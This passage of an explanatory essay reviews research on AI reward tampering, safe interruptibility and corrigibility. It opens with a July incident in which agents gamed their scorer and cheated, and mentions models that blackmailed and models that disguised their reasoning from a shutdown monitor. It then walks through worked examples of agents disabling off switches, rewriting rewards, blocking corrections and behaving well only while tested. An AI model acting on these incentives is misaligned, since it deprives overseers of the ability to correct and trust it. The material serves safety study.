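The July incident meets part of this standard. The agents tried to influence how they were scored, and continued for days after finding a way to produce the right answers. An agent that only wanted to solve its task, or to hand in a correct answer, would have had no reason to keep trying. This is better evidence for the second view than a case where a model writes in the expected answers to a test.

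It still falls well short of proof. The agents were assigned to pass the test, so trying to satisfy the scorer doesn't show that they valued a score for its own sake. An evaluation score also isn't necessarily a reward in the sense used here, because it need not change the model. And some agents deliberately ended their own attempts so they could gather information for the others, which is odd for an agent that wants a high score for itself. Many of them may have thought they had little to lose, since they expected the scorer to disqualify agents that had seen a stolen answer. But others risked failing their own tasks to try out ways of cheating.

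Kutasov's results fit the first view better. The blackmail seems to have come mainly from expectations the model had before its reward training, and reading stories about well-behaved AIs reduced it. Stories should not have changed the behaviour of a model that cared only about its score. However, these tests didn't offer the model a score, so they couldn't have revealed much interest in one.

The evidence suggests that some models have learned a general interest in passing whatever check they face, and that this interest can persist beyond the tasks on which they learned it. This is broader than a collection of separate tricks, but it is not a desire for reward itself. It may still be bad enough in practice, since the people at Hugging Face had the same problem whichever motive the agents had.

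Whether a model has learned bad habits or is pursuing the score affects how well retraining fixes it. If it has bad habits, developers can find the tasks that rewarded them, repair the scorers and retrain the model. A model that pursued the score would also behave better under a better scorer, but only where it expected the scorer to detect bad behavior, so retraining would look more successful than it was.

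Researchers could adapt the test that Adams and Dickinson gave their rats to check whether an agent studies the scorer to get a high score or out of habit. They could convince the agent that nobody would record or use its score, while leaving the task as important as before. An agent that wants a high score should then stop studying the scorer, as the rats with little training pressed less for pellets that now made them ill, while an agent acting out of habit might carry on. But the agent would have to believe the researchers, and the agents in July were already wrong about how their test worked.

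## Theoretical agents that can interfere with their reward or their override

Nobody set the goals of the agents in July directly, so it is hard to know what they wanted. Theorists avoid this difficulty by assuming that an agent pursues a particular objective perfectly. They can then work out whether it would have a reason to disable its off switch or rewrite its reward. The results are exact, but they apply to a real agent only to the extent that it resembles the imagined one.

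### A robot that learns to stay out of the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If we ignore travel time, going outside earns 0.5 on average. Because the interruptions have become part of its task, the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes, although its designers wanted it to go outside.

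Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to put the interruption inside the agent. When someone presses the button, a fixed policy, such as standing still, temporarily takes over the agent's actions. Like a Pavlovian response, it does this regardless of what the learner prefers. They call a learner safely interruptible if, with enough experience, it comes to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

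Whether a learner has this property depends on how it learns from the forced actions. We can picture the example in the proof as two rooms. A robot earns 0.9 for each step it stays in the near room, and 1 for moving to the far room or for each step it stays there. But on each step in the far room, the button has a chance θ of forcing the robot back to the near room for no reward. The discount γ is 0.5.

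Staying in the near room is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 and so on, which adds up to 1.8. Without interruptions, the far room is worth 2. To include them, let N be the value of starting in the near room and always heading for the far one, and F the value of being in the far room:

N = 1 + 0.5F

F = (1 − θ)(1 + 0.5F) + θ(0.5N)

Solving these gives N = 4/(2 + θ). At θ = 0.5, N is 1.6, so the robot would earn more by staying in the near room, as it would for any θ above 2/9.

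Two standard learning rules lead to different choices. Both store a value Q for each action in each situation and move it towards a target:

- in Sarsa, the target is r + γQ(next situation, the action that actually follows)
- in Q-learning, it is r + γQ(next situation, the best action there)

When the button sends the robot back, Sarsa's target includes the forced return. The value of going to the far room falls below the value of staying put, so the robot learns to avoid the room where people interrupt it. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best action in the far room, which is to stay there. A forced return changes only the stored value of returning, so the far room keeps its value of 2 and the robot keeps going there.

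Sarsa becomes safe if its target uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced action. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe-Sarsa. Both safe learners predict their own future incorrectly, so they get a reward of 1.6 instead of the 1.8 they could have had.

### What the proof needs

The proof assumes a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The learning rate must shrink, but not too fast. The agent must also try every action in every situation infinitely often, while its random exploration gradually decreases.

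That last condition conflicts with having a reliable button. If the button always removed the robot from the far room at once, the robot would never learn what staying there is worth. The agent therefore has to ignore some presses, but the share it ignores shrinks towards zero. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, this share can be 1/log t after t steps, which is still about 7% after a million steps. They leave open whether the button could become reliable faster.

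"Safely Interruptible Agents" also proves that an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate can be designed so that it does not learn to resist interruption. This is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist interruption. However, no computer could run that agent, and its guarantee concerns average performance over time.

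Ignoring interruptions is also a poor policy when they are predictable. A robot that people stop every night at two should put down its boxes beforehand, but a robot that expects no interruptions has no reason to. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), this approach is also limited because the agent's description of the world must leave out the agent itself and the shutdown signal. If a planner's model includes the shutdown button, the planner may treat it as another obstacle.

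The proof for Q-learning also assumes a separate stored value for every action in every situation. A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, so a forced return might also lower its estimate of the value of staying.

### Learners that ignore the off switch and drink the whisky

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that whether an agent ignores interruptions depends on the objective its learning rule converges to. Earlier researchers thought Q-learning ignored interruptions because it can learn about one policy while following another, but Safe-Sarsa learns about the policy it follows and still ignores them. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that receive the most reward, take every interruption into account.

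In one experiment, an agent chose whether to do a task in a simulation or for real, and whether to do it honestly or cheat by exploiting a flaw in the reward. Honest work earned 0 points in the simulation and 2 in reality, and cheating earned 1 more in each. Before the agent could do the real task, a supervisor tested it in the simulation. If it cheated there, the supervisor made it abort the real task, and it lost 3 points. Each method learned the same behaviour in all 100 of its runs.

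| Learning method | What the agent learned | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa | choose the real task and try to cheat everywhere | −3 |
| Sarsa | choose the simulation and cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | behave in the simulation and cheat in reality | 3 |

Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa earned the least, but Langlois and Everitt call them arguably preferable, because the supervisor caught them every time and could see that the reward had a flaw. The evolved agent behaved well during the test, which hid the flaw.

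Another experiment showed the disadvantage of ignoring interruptions. An agent could drink whisky on the way to its goal for a small reward, but doing so made its later moves partly random. Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa did not disable their off switch, but they drank the whisky. Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. These algorithms treat an override and drunkenness alike because both replace the action the agent chose. A designer can model drunkenness as part of the world, but has to know in advance which changes the agent should take into account.

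Orseau and Armstrong weren't sure that methods that adjust a policy directly could be made safe. Language models usually learn this way. If interruptions reduce a model's reward in training, such a method should reinforce any behavior that avoided them. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites evidence that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, but this evidence doesn't show that they learned to do so from interruptions.

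### Ten steps of reward

An agent that can alter the program that computes its reward can sometimes get more reward by doing so than by working honestly. Suppose it has ten steps and gets a reward of 1 for each step of honest work. It can also spend one step, for no reward, altering the program so that every later step records 2. Ten steps of work yield 10, while altering the program first yields 9 × 2 = 18. Altering the program yields more than honest work whenever at least three steps remain.

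Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, compare two ways for an agent to evaluate a plan. Let sₜ be the situation at step t and Rₜ the reward function in force at that step. The agent can add up

- the recorded reward, Rₜ(sₜ), for each future step
- the reward by its present function, R_now(sₜ), for each future step

The agent that counts recorded reward prefers 18 to 10. It might still work honestly for a while if it expected its designers to notice the tampering and shut it down, since a shutdown after four altered steps would leave it with only 8. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that such an agent would therefore wait to tamper until it could stop people from interfering, so it would have a motive to deceive them and avoid shutdown even before it tampered.

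The agent that uses its present function gains nothing by altering the program. A step of work is worth 1 to it, whatever the altered program would record. If it altered the program and then went on working, it would get 9 by its present function instead of 10.

### An agent that foresees its own correction

An agent that evaluates outcomes with its current reward function has no incentive to inflate its reward, but it may have an incentive to stop its designers from changing that function. Suppose the designers realise they have been rewarding the wrong job. After three steps, they will install a new function that gives a reward of 1 per step for a different job, which has no value under the old function. The agent can use its first step to block the correction.

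| How the agent evaluates plans | Accept the correction | Block it first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By recorded reward | 10 | 9 | accept |
| By its present function, expecting to change | 3 | 9 | block |
| By its present function, not expecting to change | 10 | 9 | accept |

The second agent predicts that it will do three steps of the old job and then switch, so it blocks the correction for the same reason Byrnes's disarmament campaigner refuses the drug. The third agent plans as if it will do the old job for all ten steps, so it sees nothing to gain from blocking the correction and switches when it arrives. The first agent also accepts this correction, but it would rather alter the program to record 2.

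Everitt and colleagues took the idea for the third agent from Orseau and Armstrong. Like the Q-learning robot, this agent leaves people in control because it doesn't expect their intervention to affect what it does later.

They illustrate the three designs in a small grid where the agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user corrects the function if the agent passes nearby. The agent that maximises recorded reward changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The agent that foresees the user's correction avoids the user and collects rocks. The agent that doesn't foresee it makes no effort to avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function and it collects diamonds.

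The third design isn't always the best. It may push rocks into the goal area and later have to remove them. It also won't protect its reward function from accidents, and it would take the quickest route to its goal even if that route damaged the function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that a 2016 analysis had already identified this risk of indifference. Designers therefore have to decide whether protection from accidents or freedom to make corrections matters more.

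The proof that the third agent has no reason to influence its reward function assumes that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that it rewards states of the world, not features of the function itself. The first assumption fails if others can read the function, because the agent might then change it to look more trustworthy. The proof that the second agent has reason only to preserve its function also assumes that the function reveals nothing about what will happen next. Otherwise, the agent might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

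### Fake diamonds

An agent can also give its reward function false input without changing the function. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grids, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens. Having the agent judge its plans by its present reward function doesn't prevent this, because the unchanged function counts the pictures as diamonds.

One solution is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs instead of the camera image, since an agent that taped up the pictures knows they aren't diamonds. But the reward function then has to interpret those beliefs correctly. If the agent stores 90% confidence that it has a diamond as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and later learning reverses the order, the same function would reward it for believing it has no diamond. Byrnes's steering subsystem similarly depends on predictions from the learner it steers.

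Another solution is to have the agent treat the reward its designers intend as an unknown fact, which gives it an incentive to learn what that reward is. In the first grid, such an agent would go to the user as soon as possible. But its designers have to specify how people's behaviour reveals their wishes, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The incentive to learn might also lead it to interrogate people by force.

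### Judging updates with imperfect estimates

In these proofs, the agent can apply its exact reward function to an imagined future. The learner in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* has only estimates learned from past rewards, and those estimates may be wrong.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested the idea of using an agent's present value estimates to judge what it should learn. When an experience brings a surprising reward, their agent simulates further training with and without that experience. It evaluates both resulting policies with its present estimates and discards the experience if learning from it would lead to a worse policy.

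In one grid, the agent was supposed to push a box upwards, but a faulty cell at the bottom gave 5 points. An ordinary learner kept returning to the cell and pushed the box down. The new method discarded those experiences and learned to push the box up. Across four grids and three simulated robot tasks, the method did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward.

The agent first needed experience that contained no cheating. In the box task, 300 training steps in a safe version were enough in every run, but without this training the agent cheated like the ordinary learner. The early training may explain much of the success. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the check and froze the reward estimates after the safe training, the agent still matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In a task where a bucket made every cell look like a watered tomato, the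 method worked only because the researchers gave the agent a model of the true state.

They also prove that if the agent's estimate of a policy's true value is never off by more than ε, the agent will reject any experience that would make its policy worse by more than 2ε. With ε = 3, the agent might overrate the new policy by 3 and underrate its current one by 3, so it could accept a change that lowers the true value by up to 6. The proof doesn't guarantee that ε will be small.

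If the agent has already learned to value a flaw, that flaw will pass the check, and a correction might fail it because the agent's current estimates could count the correction as a loss. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a badly calibrated start can entrench bad preferences.

### Paying an agent to accept changes

Hudson proposes changing the agent's goal so that it accepts corrections. In one example, an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it can first take a detour to a button that prevents such requests. The agent takes the detour if designers forbid it to refuse requests, but if they reward it for accepting them, it goes back over the tile to trigger more requests.

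Hudson's method lets the agent refuse any change to its goal without penalty. It rewards each action immediately with the value that action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all changes, and adds a small bonus for accepting them. Suppose reaching the target gives a reward of 10, the detour reduces that by 1, a request to change the goal comes half the time, and the bonus is 0.1.

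| Plan | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there and accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first and refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first and accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent's best plan is now to go straight to the target and accept any request. The method worked in simple grids, and using it in prompts greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to avoid a monitor that could shut them down. But blocking a request must always leave the agent worse off, or it has no reason to prefer leaving the channel open. The agent also has to accurately predict the value of refusing.

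Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that maximising a single sum of rewards cannot guarantee every property usually required of a correctable agent. The result applies to agents that can be switched off, can rewire their reward and can reach catastrophes that the reward mistakenly favours. Nayebi instead proposes five separate scores, weighting deference to people most heavily and the task least.

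Nayebi also offers a guarantee for agents that learn these scores imperfectly and act over many steps. It requires each safety margin to exceed anything the agent could gain or lose later. By Nayebi's formulas, this is possible only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, meaning that a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of an immediate one. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover agents that plan far ahead.

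### When training produces a different objective

Everitt and colleagues' tampering results concern agents that already have the stated objective. They don't address what a trained model learns to pursue. The CoinRun agent, for example, had learned to run right, so it would have pressed a button that altered its reward only if the button was in its path.

Research on tampering often sets aside such agents. According to *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), most of it considers cases where exploiting the reward is the best policy and tests only whether agents find the exploit. Byrnes thinks a learner may not come to want reward even in those cases. One reason is that learning may mainly give credit to whatever came just before an unexpected reward, such as the sight of food, and not to the reward signal itself.

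But a planner whose goal isn't reward may still block its own retraining, like the second agent in the ten-step example. It would then be protecting whatever goal it learned, which may never have matched its reward function.
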